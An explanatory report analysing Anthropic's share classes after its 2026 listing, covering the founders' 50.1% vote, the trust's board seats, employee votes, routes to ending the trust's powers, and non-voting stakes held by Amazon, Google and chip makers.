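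Turnout can also matter, because a charter amendment or merger needs a majority of all outstanding votes. In the example with 499 Class A votes and 501 Class F votes, suppose only 300 Class A votes are cast, 180 in favour and 120 against. Class F splits in the same proportion, adding about 301 votes in favour. The proposal has 60% of the votes cast but only about 481 of the 1,000 outstanding, so it fails. A deadlock among the founders therefore favours the status quo on such changes.

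### When the founders' share ends

Class F has no expiry date, so the founders could keep it for decades. But according to Libnanews, if Founder LLC has fewer than three qualifying founders for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it after a further 450 days, or about 18 months in total. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share's special rights.

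Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that founders keep their say in the company even if they give away 98% of their shares. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, well within that limit.

Very few people could come to control the 50.1% before the sunset applies. If a majority means a majority of the remaining members, it takes four votes when six founders are left, three when there are five or four, and two when there are three. Two founders could then direct the share indefinitely, as long as a third still qualified. The 450-day period is also long enough to include at least one annual election of directors, so whoever directs the share during that period may help to choose directors once more before the share disappears.

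Once Class F no longer exists, Class A holders take over the general votes, and Class E ends too. The trust keeps Class T unless its powers have ended separately. The board also changes. KSL, which carried a Reuters report on the filing, describes a staggered board, with directors split into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms, so shareholders elect only about a third of the board each year.

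On a board of seven, the groups would probably have two, two and three seats. If each group contained one of the three seats that the trust does not fill, Class A holders would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, instead of one if every seat came up each year. Delaware law also lets shareholders remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise.

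Staggered boards were once a common defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect all their directors annually. At Anthropic the defence would matter most if Class T had also ended, because a buyer with most of the Class A votes could then choose every director but would need to win at two annual meetings to get a majority. While the trust still elects a majority of the board, the staggered terms only slow changes to the minority.

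Anthropic describes such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL adds that directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions even if Class T passed to someone not committed to the mission.

### A board election, seat by seat

Before the listing, the board had seven seats. loops recorded who held each seat on October 7, 2026 and who had the right to fill it. The last column of the table applies the new rules to those seats.

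| Seat | Director on October 7, 2026 | Who filled the seat before the listing | Who fills it after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| 2 | Chris Liddell | The trust | The trust |
| 3 | Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| 4 | Vacant | The trust | The trust |
| 5 | Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | General vote |
| 6 | Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | General vote |
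| 7 | Yasmin Razavi | Voting preferred shareholders | General vote |

The trust alone fills the first four seats, by voting its single share. The founders and the public have no vote on these seats.

The remaining three seats go to a general vote. In the example with 1,000 votes, Founder LLC can give 501 votes to its candidate for each of these seats, so a rival supported by every Class A share would lose with 499. Four founders who agree can therefore fill all three seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, have two of the seven votes in Founder LLC, so they need two other founders to be certain of re-election.

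The preferred investors lost their one board seat in the listing. All five new classes are common stock, and the general vote now covers every seat the trust does not control. The investors' former seat goes to the founders, which is probably the largest shift of board power in the listing.

Adding seats to the board would not take the majority away from the trust. According to Trading Center, the charter reserves a bare majority of directors for Class T, which is four on a board of seven and five on a board of eight or nine. However, Trading Center says that special conditions apply to one of the directors the trust elects, and thezvi likewise found that one Class T seat is "trickier" than the others. If the trust could not freely choose one of its four directors on a board of seven, it would have full control of only three seats, the same number as the founders.

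### What 50.1% of the votes decides

The founders' share decides any general matter that needs only a majority of votes, including the election of directors outside the trust's control and shareholder proposals. For example, an investor proposal that Anthropic publish more about its safety testing would fail if four founders opposed it, even if every Class A vote were in favor.

The founders have less power over mergers and charter amendments, because the board must approve these first. The trust's directors could refuse to put a merger forward, and the founders could vote down one that the board supported. The directors and founders together could approve an ordinary merger even if every other Class A holder voted against it, unless the charter requires more than a majority.

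Several things lie outside the 50.1% altogether:

- The share has no vote on the trust's directors.
- It does not count in another class's separate vote, such as one on an amendment that would harm Class A, although the founders can vote their personal Class A shares there.
- Changes to the trust's powers follow separate rules, in which employees' Class E shares also vote.

The share also does not let the founders run the company through shareholder votes. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly either, since its power is to elect and remove directors. If trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would need four directors willing to vote for one. They could replace unwilling directors, subject to the unusual terms on one seat.

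The general vote fills Amodei's seat on the board, so four founders could re-elect him as a director even if the trust's directors dismissed him as chief executive. He would then sit on the board that supervises his successor.

### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq calls a listed company "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. It exempts controlled companies from its usual requirements for a majority of independent directors, an independent committee to set executives' pay, and oversight by independent directors of the choice of board candidates. Controlled companies must still have an independent audit committee to supervise their accounts.

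Reports differ on why Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company. KSL and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report, attribute the status to the trust's right to elect a majority of the board. The Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' Class F share and argues that Anthropic issued the share just before the offering so that it would have the status from the first day of trading. The trust's right is the more convincing explanation, because Nasdaq's test concerns the election of directors and the founders' share carries no vote on most of them. If so, Anthropic would still be a controlled company after Class F ended, for as long as the trust kept its power.

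Anthropic uses only one of the exemptions so far. Daniela Amodei, its president, sits on the nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have to consist entirely of independent directors. Financial Express reports that independent directors make up a majority of the board and all of the audit and compensation committees. Anthropic could reverse these choices while it remains a controlled company.

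The exemption Anthropic does use probably has a limited effect on who becomes a director. The trust selects its own directors, and the founders can decide who fills the general seats through Class F whether or not one of them is on the nominating committee. But a nominating committee usually also helps set the board's rules and review its performance, and having an executive on it weakens independent oversight. The safety and risk committee, by contrast, consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust.

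### The case for the structure and its risks

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Its mission may require decisions that cost money, and shareholders with enough votes could punish the directors who make them. Giving the founders a majority of votes protects those decisions from a fall in the share price or a campaign by an activist investor. Because seven people share the power, no single founder has the kind of control Elon Musk has at SpaceX. The seven have worked together since before they left OpenAI in 2020.

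The argument is strongest as a defence against outside investors, who might otherwise replace the three general directors and put pressure on the rest. It is weaker as a defence of the mission against the founders. The Class F rules do not require the founders to vote for safety when it conflicts with the company's commercial interests, and Anthropic's first draft shows that it had at least considered listing with the trust alone. Whether the founders' share protects the mission therefore depends on four of these seven people continuing to care about it, and Class A holders cannot replace them if they do not.

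Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. The founders' 1.7 billion shares would then be about a tenth of the company, and about 2% once they had given away the 80% they have pledged. With so little left to gain from a higher share price, they may find it easier to put the mission first, but the other owners would bear nearly all of the loss if the founders made a bad decision.

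Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the result of a shareholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". This is accurate whenever four founders agree on a matter that Class F can decide, but Class A holders regain influence in a deadlock or in a separate vote of their class. Anthropic also warns that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, so selling or donating their shares would not reduce it.

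Anthropic also acknowledges the risk that the structure could discourage a takeover. Buyers usually offer more than the market price for a whole company, and shareholders in most listed companies can accept by selling their shares or voting for the deal. At Anthropic, a buyer who acquired every Class A share on the market would still have less than half of the general votes and no power over the trust's seats. Ordinary holders could miss a profitable offer because the founders or the trust's directors disliked the buyer. Anthropic treats this as a drawback, but the ability to block a buyer is also one of the structure's purposes, since the company worries about its technology reaching an authoritarian government.

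The company also warns that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies often defend costly safety measures by saying that they pay off in the long term, but Anthropic does not promise that here. As NDTV Profit notes, it may delay or abandon a business opportunity for its public benefit purpose, and the value of Class A shares could fall as a result.

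Buyers in the offering could read these terms first, since the five classes and the founders' 50.1% appear on the prospectus's cover. The Legal 500's lawyer thinks a listing is the right time to create such control, because buyers who dislike it can pay less. He contrasts Anthropic with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders tried to add similar control seven years after its listing and are now in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

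## Who can change or end the powers of Anthropic's trust after the listing

The founders' share carries no vote on the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. To choose the whole board, the founders would have to change or end the trust's powers. Until the listing, shareholders could do that without the trustees if they had either 85% of all votes or the support of the founders and two groups of preferred investors. Anthropic now has only common stock, so the three-group vote could not continue in its old form and the company needed new terms.

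The terms for changing or ending the trust's powers are on the public record. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists 33 exhibits to the October filing, including five charter and bylaw documents, the founders' agreement and the trust agreement, which Anthropic had kept private since 2023. Journalists have written much less about these documents than about the 50.1%. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026), Trading Center and Libnanews' *Anthropic* all describe the trust's right to elect most of the board. None of them gives the vote needed to change that right, the conditions on one of the trust's seats, the matters on which employees vote, or the procedure for amending the trust agreement. Some ways of changing or ending the trust's powers are still fairly clear, because Delaware law governs them whatever the charter adds.

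| Route | Who must agree | Threshold | Can the trustees refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment that weakens Class T | The board, shareholders as a whole, and the trust | At least a majority of directors and of general votes, plus the single Class T share | Yes |
| Conversion of Class T | The trust and several share classes, under the September 2026 charter | A supermajority | Yes, if the November charter kept this term |
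| Transfer or ending of Class T under a term already in the charter | Probably the founders and employees, perhaps other shareholders too | Missing from the news accounts | Probably not |
| Merger | The board and shareholders as a whole | A majority of directors and of outstanding votes | Through their directors, but perhaps not through their share |
| Change to the trust agreement | Before the listing, trustees and shareholders together, or a shareholder supermajority | Missing from the news accounts | Before the listing, not against a large enough supermajority |
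| Replacement of trustees | The other trustees | The trustees' own vote | Yes, unless a court or a change to the trust agreement intervenes |

### Amending the charter

A charter amendment first needs a board resolution. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, so the other three directors need the vote of at least one trust appointee to pass it. The amendment then needs a majority of all outstanding votes, which four founders can supply alone through Class F.

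The last step, the class vote, protects the trust best. As the only holder of Class T, the trust can block an amendment that would take away its right to elect directors, even if the whole board and every other shareholder support it.

Libnanews notes that Anthropic's charter also sets separate conditions for amending Class T. If Anthropic kept its old rule that 75% of the board must approve such a change, six of the seven directors would now have to agree, and any two of the trust's appointees could block it.

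The class vote covers the trust's own rights, but the value of those rights depends on other parts of the charter. Section 141, for example, lets a charter give some directors more votes than others. An amendment could give two votes each to the three directors elected by the general vote. Class T would still elect a majority of the directors, but its four appointees would have only four votes to the others' six. The trustees would argue that the amendment harms their special right, and the company could answer that the right hasn't changed. Delaware's courts read the class vote narrowly, so the outcome isn't obvious. The trust's directors could stop the board from approving such an amendment if they voted together. A few words in the charter would also prevent the problem altogether, and Anthropic may well have included them.

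### Converting or transferring the share

According to loops' reading of the September 2026 charter, Class T converts only if both the trust and a supermajority of several share classes agree, so nobody can use conversion to take away the trust's power without its consent.

Transferring the trust's Class T share could change or end its powers. The 2024 charter called its shareholder failsafe the "Transfer Approval Threshold", and Anthropic still expects that the share might leave the trust. According to The Standard, the company's prospectus discusses the possibility that Class T could cease to exist or be acquired by someone with no commitment to the mission.

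Shareholders normally have to agree to give up their shares, but under Section 151 a charter can let the company convert or redeem shares without the owner's agreement when a stated event occurs. Anthropic's other special shares already work this way. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company will redeem Class F and Class E without payment at the end of the transition that follows the departure of most founders.

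The event stated in the charter could also be a vote. For example, the charter could provide that Class T passes to a new holder, or disappears, once a given supermajority of other shareholders approves. The trust would have no class vote on this, because the shareholders would be using the charter rather than amending it. The trustees would have had their chance to object when Anthropic adopted the term. If the November charter reduced the trust's rights through an ordinary amendment, section 242 required the trust's consent, so the trustees must have voted for it.

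### Merging or selling the company

A merger can remove a charter right without a class vote unless the charter expressly gives the class a vote on mergers, and no such wording for Class T appears in the news accounts. Without it, the trust relies on its four directors to block a merger, because the board must approve one before shareholders vote, and Founder LLC can provide the shareholder majority by itself. A vacancy among the trust's seats is therefore more dangerous in a merger than in an amendment, where the Class T share gives the trustees a second veto.

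The trust's directors have some legal room to refuse a buyer. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that public benefit corporations need not get the highest reasonable price when they are up for sale. Directors could reject the highest offer, or choose a lower bidder with better safety commitments, with less fear of losing a lawsuit. The ruling would also help directors who wanted to accept a low price from a buyer the founders liked.

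The board and a majority of outstanding votes can also approve a sale of substantially all of the company's assets under section 271. The trust would keep its board seats, but the company would no longer make AI. The September charter requires Anthropic to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trustees time to replace directors who supported the sale. They would have to act quickly, because the notice requirement doesn't give them a veto.

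### The trust agreement and the trustees

Shareholders might find it easier to change who controls Class T, by amending the trust agreement, than to change Class T itself. The trust has no class vote on such an amendment because the charter stays the same. The amended agreement could, for instance, let the founders name the trustees or require the trustees to choose directors from a list. The trust would still elect a majority of the board, but someone else would decide whom it elected.

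In 2023, Morley and colleagues described a single set of amendment procedures for the trust agreement and the charter. If the two still share those procedures, changing the trust agreement probably requires the same vote as changing Class T. This is an inference, because the listing changed the share classes on which the 2023 procedures depended.

Trustees can be replaced without an amendment, because they elect their own successors. Their terms last one year, so control of the trust can change quickly. Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs all joined between January and October 2026, and three trustees are a majority of five. If three new trustees shared a view that the others opposed, they could choose each later trustee and, through the Class T shares, most of Anthropic's directors.

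Outsiders have little say over the trust's powers. A Delaware court can remove a trustee who breaks the terms of a trust, but only if someone with the right to enforce those terms asks it to. Under the 2023 design, the company and long-standing shareholders had that right. Poor judgment about AI safety would probably not count as a breach.

### Class E, the employees' votes

Anthropic wrote on the cover of its prospectus that it would create Class E shares when the offering closed and issue them to employees other than the co-founders. The shares give holders only a vote, with no claim on dividends or sale proceeds. The company counts only the seven members of Founder LLC as co-founders, so Benjamin Mann, who is not a member, would seem to qualify as an ordinary employee.

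thezvi describes Class E votes as almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. If they were exactly proportional, an engineer who had pledged 200,000 shares would have 20 times the votes of a colleague who had pledged 10,000. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but most Class E votes probably belong to a much smaller group who joined early, own a lot of stock and have pledged much of it to charity. Recent recruits may have almost no Class E votes.

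This weighting makes some sense. People who have pledged shares will not personally gain from them if the price rises, so they should find it easier to favour the mission when it costs money. But an employee who plans to fund medical research with those shares still has a reason to want a higher price, and pledging some shares does not change the owner's interest in the rest.

Rijo reports that employees forfeit the shares if they go to work for a competitor, and that the whole class ends when Class F does. The forfeiture rule, as Rijo describes it, covers only moves to competitors, so someone who left for a university or a government job might keep their votes. Someone who resigned in protest over safety would lose them by joining another AI company, which is where many AI researchers would look for their next job.

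The cover of the prospectus describes what Class E decides only as "certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls them "specified protections". A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the employees' stock would supply tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

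Tie-breaking votes would be useless in a general vote because Founder LLC has 50.1%, so there can be no tie unless the founders are deadlocked. Class E can therefore affect the outcome only where the charter excludes Class F from the count, requires more than a simple majority, or gives employees a separate vote. All three provisions would most likely apply to changes to the trust's powers.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

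Founders and employees cannot amend away Class T, because the trust has a class vote. They also cannot push through a merger unless at least one of the trust's directors helps them or a trust seat is empty. These ordinary routes do not support one of thezvi's main conclusions from the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The claim makes sense if the charter or the trust agreement contains a vote that works without the trustees' consent, and there is evidence that one of them does. Such a vote existed before the listing. Anthropic has written terms for transferring Class T, and it has created a class of employee stock that would have very little to vote on without such a vote. In addition, thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, as you would expect if the power to overrule the trust depended on Class F and Class E and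 ended with them. The best evidence against such a vote is loops' reading that conversion needs the trust's consent, but that reading doesn't rule out a term that moves the share to a new holder or changes the trust agreement.

The founders' chances of winning such a vote depend on the threshold and on whether Class F counts. On Financial Express's figures, the founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, out of roughly 17 billion Anthropic shares in total. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are non-voting Class N, according to thezvi, and technology partners bought another 313 million Class N shares in November. Amazon's and Google's earlier stakes are also non-voting. Fewer than 16 billion shares are therefore Class A. The table assumes 14 billion, which gives the founders about 12% of the class.

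| Share of votes needed | Extra Class A shares the founders need if Class F counts | Extra Class A shares they need if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | none | 5.3 billion (43% of the shares they don't own) |
| Two-thirds | 2.9 billion (24%) | 7.6 billion (62%) |
| 75% | 5.3 billion (43%) | 8.8 billion (72%) |
| 85% | 8.1 billion (66%) | 10.2 billion (83%) |

With Class F and their own shares, the founders have about 56% of the general votes, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone. That figure would be about 57% if there are 12 billion Class A shares and about 55% if there are 15.8 billion. Even a two-thirds vote would require the votes of 2.9 billion more shares, more than twice the 1.127 billion that the public bought in the offering. The founders would therefore have to persuade early investors or employees who own Class A shares.

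These figures assume that all seven founders agree. Four of them can direct Class F, but the other three could vote about 730 million shares against the change, and the four would then need that many more from other shareholders. Some decisions inside Founder LLC also require more than a simple majority, and it would make sense for using Class F against the trust to be one of them.

If the founders donate the 80% they have pledged and the charities vote those shares independently, the founders would be left with about 340 million Class A votes. They may keep some of the other votes, though. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies, documents that transfer the right to vote, which give Dario Amodei the votes on shares held by charities.

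The founders have no Class E votes, because the class excludes them. If the charter requires separate approval from Class E, the founders need the support of employees who together pledged more than half of the pledged shares, assuming votes are proportional to pledges and a majority is enough. If Class E votes were instead counted together with all the others, employees would have less power, because the founders could make up any shortfall with investors' votes. thezvi is probably right that the trustees can lose their powers against their will. It is less certain that founders and employees can take those powers away without any outside investor, because Anthropic may also require a Class A vote.

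Unless the charter or bylaws authorise others, only the board can call a special meeting of shareholders, and the trust elects most of the board. Delaware allows shareholders to act by written consent without a meeting unless the charter forbids it, as many listed companies' charters do. If Anthropic's charter forbids it, the directors elected by the trust might be able to delay a vote against the trust until the next annual meeting. In the meantime, the trustees could replace directors, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive.

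### The seat with special conditions

The trust may have less than full control over one of its four seats. Anthropic says the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors. Trading Center traces the exception to article VII of the final charter, which attaches conditions to one director, but it does not explain what those conditions are.

The conditions could limit whom the trust may choose for the seat, or limit its power to remove that person. Either limit would matter most at the board stage, where the three directors from the general vote need one more director's support to propose a charter amendment or approve a merger. They would most likely try to persuade a trust appointee whom the trustees could not remove. If the condition is minor, such as requiring a professional qualification, the trust's four seats are as secure as they look.

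### Whether there should be a way out

Anthropic's trustees can be wrong, and only other trustees vote on them. If a government, a wealthy donor or a single faction gained influence over three trustees, those three could fill four board seats with people who shared its aims. The founders' 50.1% could not prevent this, because Class F does not vote on those seats, and public shareholders could not prevent it either. Without an override, the remaining remedy would be a court, which could act against trustees who broke the rules but probably not against those who followed them and did the job badly.

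The trust also has almost no record to judge it by. As of October 2026, its appointees had been a majority of the sitting directors for only a few weeks, so it would be rash to give it permanent, unchecked control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

The argument against letting founders and employees remove the trust's powers is that they include the people the trust is supposed to check. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives when its decisions would reach far beyond Anthropic. At such moments, the people most likely to disagree with the trustees are the executives who want to go ahead, and two of the seven founders run the company.

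The old override at least needed the support of people with different interests. In 2024, Stein-Perlman worried in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that large outside investors might use it. The override thezvi describes would belong to insiders, and the original reason for an override, protecting investors from the trustees, applies poorly to it.

Employees are a partial answer, since thousands of people are harder to win over than seven, and many of them joined Anthropic because they take AI risk seriously. But the founders hired and lead them, and staff who have just built a new model may want to release it. Some commenters on the original design wanted any override to require the agreement of many independent people, with votes that rose more slowly than shareholdings so that large holders could not dominate. Class E gives employees their own say, but its votes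 are tied to pledged shares, so the largest pledgers can dominate.

Another worry from the same period is that an activist investor could buy enough shares to overrule the trust, install managers who care only about profit and sell when the price rises. Class F now makes this nearly impossible in any vote where it counts. Once Class F and Class E are gone, the risk depends on what the charter puts in their place. If 75% of Class A were enough, the shares would cost about $870 billion at the offering price. No activist has that much money, so the realistic danger would be a coalition of the large funds that already own the stock.

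### What would bind the directors without Class T

If Class T ended while Class F remained, the founders could elect all seven directors, because the general vote would cover every seat. If both classes had ended, Class A holders would elect all seven.

Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation, so its directors would have to weigh investors' interests against its stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

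Listing has made it easier for shareholders to sue over this duty, because shareholders of a listed company can qualify with $2 million of stock instead of 2% of the shares. At the offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 Class A shares. If the company were still private, they would need the full 2%, about 340 million shares worth some $28 billion. But the duty is loose, and CNA points out that very few cases show how a court would apply it.

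Anthropic's public benefit purpose can also be amended. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company drop its public benefit with board approval and a simple majority of the outstanding votes. Unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher threshold, four founders who had ended the trust's powers could elect a board willing to propose that change, then pass it with Class F votes alone.

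## Anthropic's investors without votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, each more than the seven founders' combined 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). But neither company can vote on general matters, and nor can the chip companies that bought shares alongside the listing. They can still influence Anthropic through a few rights that Delaware law guarantees, and through contracts to supply it with money and computing power ("compute").

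### What Amazon, Google and the chip companies own

Amazon and Google invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and committed up to $20 billion more. It also reports that Google invested $2 billion in 2023 and later another $10 billion, with up to $30 billion to follow.

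The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. At the lower price, $1 billion of notes becomes about 478 million shares, worth nearly $40 billion at the $83 offering price. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had exchanged some of its notes for preferred stock before the listing. After the listing, both companies' Anthropic shares were Class N, which has no votes.

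On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its public offering and a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) lists the seven buyers in the placement as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. They paid about $26 billion for 313 million Class N shares.

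The $26 billion included money that Google had already promised to invest, according to a passage of Anthropic's prospectus quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*. Infobae puts Google's purchase at $10 billion, which would leave about $16 billion from the other six investors.

| Holder of Class N | Shares | Part of all Anthropic stock | Part of Class N | Value at $83 |
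|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.92 billion | 14.7% | 33.9% | $159 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.7% | 31.6% | $147 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | about 6% | about 15% | $70 billion |
| Others, including the chip companies | about 1.1 billion | about 8% | about 19% | about $90 billion |

The percentages for Amazon and Google come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, and differ slightly from those of 24/7 Wall St., which gives Amazon 1.94 billion shares. The last two rows are estimates that assume Anthropic has issued the fund's shares. If Amazon's shares are 33.9% of Class N, the class has roughly 5.6 billion shares.

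These figures also imply that only about 7.4 billion of the roughly 13 billion shares Anthropic had after the listing were Class A. The estimate of 14 billion for a vote against the trust included options and unconverted notes, which carry no votes yet, so it understated the founders' voting power. Their 1.67 billion shares are about 22% of Class A, and with Class F they have about 61% of general votes. If Class F counted in a vote to end the trust's powers, they would need about 0.8 billion more votes at a two-thirds threshold, rather than 2.9 billion, and about 3.5 billion more at an 85% threshold.

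### Why both sides wanted no votes

Anthropic has an obvious reason to deny Amazon and Google votes. The two companies rent it chips and resell its models, but they also sell rival AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Few companies would want a competitor voting on their directors. Before the listing, giving the two companies votes would also have made it easier for outside investors to override the trust.

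The investors had their own reasons to accept shares without votes, mostly related to competition law. In the United States, a company that buys a large amount of voting stock in another must normally notify the government and wait before completing the deal. Buying non-voting stock does not trigger that filing, but the authorities can still challenge the investment. In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won a case against Google over internet search, asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the request in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments.

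Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. UK merger law can apply when one company gains "material influence" over another. This is a much lower bar than control, and the influence can come from contracts or finance as well as shares. In September the CMA decided it could not investigate Amazon's deal, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was below 25%. In November it cleared Google's deal because it found that Google had not gained material influence.

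Only the Google ruling is evidence about influence, because the Amazon ruling rested on the size of the businesses. Anthropic has since grown much larger. The UK turnover threshold is now £100 million, and Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of revenue at that rate came from Britain, Anthropic's annual UK turnover would be several times the threshold. The CMA could therefore decide differently on a new or larger Amazon investment.

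### What Class N holders can still do

Delaware law gives Class N a class vote on charter amendments that would harm its rights. Amazon and Google together hold about 65% of the class, so they can jointly approve or block any such amendment. The other holders have about 35%, so no such amendment can pass unless Amazon or Google agrees. The class vote protects the value of their shares but gives them no say over the trust, the founders' share or the mission.

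Two other legal rights could matter in a dispute. Amazon and Google easily hold the $2 million of stock needed to sue directors over their public benefit duty, though an investor would be more likely to sue over neglect of profit than neglect of safety. In many mergers, shareholders can also refuse the price and ask a Delaware court to set the fair value of their shares in cash. Listed shares lose this appraisal right in some deals, but Class N is not listed. A merger partner would have to consider that Amazon and Google, with stakes worth over $300 billion, might both demand cash.

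Contracts can give investors rights that the charter does not. Rijo lists an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom and Google among the exhibits to the October filing. An investors' rights agreement usually gives large holders financial information and a way to sell their shares to the public, and much of it often ends when a company lists. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the cloud companies some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to limit the AI developers' dealings with others. The staff also warned that the deals could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that competitors lack. They mostly did not say which company had which right, so the report is better evidence about this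 type of deal than about Anthropic's.

A holder can also sell its Class N shares, which generally convert to voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If Amazon sold its whole stake to one unaffiliated fund, the fund would own about a fifth of the enlarged Class A, more than all seven founders. It couldn't outvote Class F in a general vote, but it could be decisive in a separate Class A vote or if the founders were deadlocked. Amazon could therefore choose who received votes that it couldn't cast itself. Trading Center notes that the shares from the November placement carry resale restrictions, so those buyers cannot sell them immediately.

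Anthropic's agreements also cap some stakes. Google's limit is 14.99%, which it hasn't reached. Amazon's is reported at 12%, although Amazon owns 14.7% of the stock. The most likely explanation is that the cap is measured against a broader count, including options and other shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares would be under 12% of any total above 16 billion, and estimates of that broader total start at about 17 billion.

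If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of the company. Anthropic disclosed that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap, which suggests the choice belongs to Amazon. If so, the cap protects Amazon from holding more than it wants, for example because of regulators, and does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon. Until Amazon converts the rest of its notes, it remains a lender for that part of its investment, and lenders are repaid before shareholders if a company fails.

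The last form of influence is conditional funding. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's further funding depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets and units in the public versions of the agreements. The trustees can ask the company for such information, but the public cannot tell how close Anthropic is to missing a target, or whether delaying a model release would cause it to miss one.

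### The Public Benefit Fund and the charity proxies

Two arrangements separate votes from ownership for charitable purposes. The first is the Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg. If these shares had ordinary votes, whoever ran the fund would control a block about half the size of the founders' personal holdings, and management might be tempted to use those votes.

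Making the shares non-voting avoids most of that problem. The fund's 15% of Class N could in theory matter in a class vote, but Delaware law bars a company from voting its own stock, including stock held by a subsidiary, so the fund may have no vote there either. The fund's interest in the share price is harder to remove. Because it holds Anthropic stock, it can give away more if the company does well commercially, so the charities it might support also gain from growth.

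The second arrangement, the pair of irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by charities, instead keeps votes with an insider. Ordinarily, a shareholder can cancel a proxy at any time. Under section 212 of Delaware's corporation law, a proxy stays irrevocable only while the person holding it has a legally sufficient interest in the shares or in the company. Amodei probably has such an interest as chief executive and shareholder. If he left and sold his stock, the charities might be able to take their votes back.

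The proxies belong to Amodei, not to Founder LLC, so the other six founders have no say in how he uses them. If he gave 80% of his roughly 240 million shares to charities that had signed such proxies, he would own a fifth of what he has now but keep every vote. This would hardly affect ordinary votes, where Class F already has 50.1%. It would matter more in a separate Class A vote, in a deadlock among the founders, and in any vote on the trust's powers that counts Class A. The arrangement also weakens the argument that giving shares away spreads power, because a charity that came to disagree with Anthropic about safety could sell its shares but not vote them.

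### The argument that companies drift without a vote

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for a problem with takeovers. Even if most shareholders would rather own a clean company than a slightly more valuable polluting one, a buyer who plans to pollute can take it over by offering them more than the clean company is worth. Each small shareholder knows that their decision will not determine the outcome, so they sell, and the company ends up run in a way most of its owners did not want.

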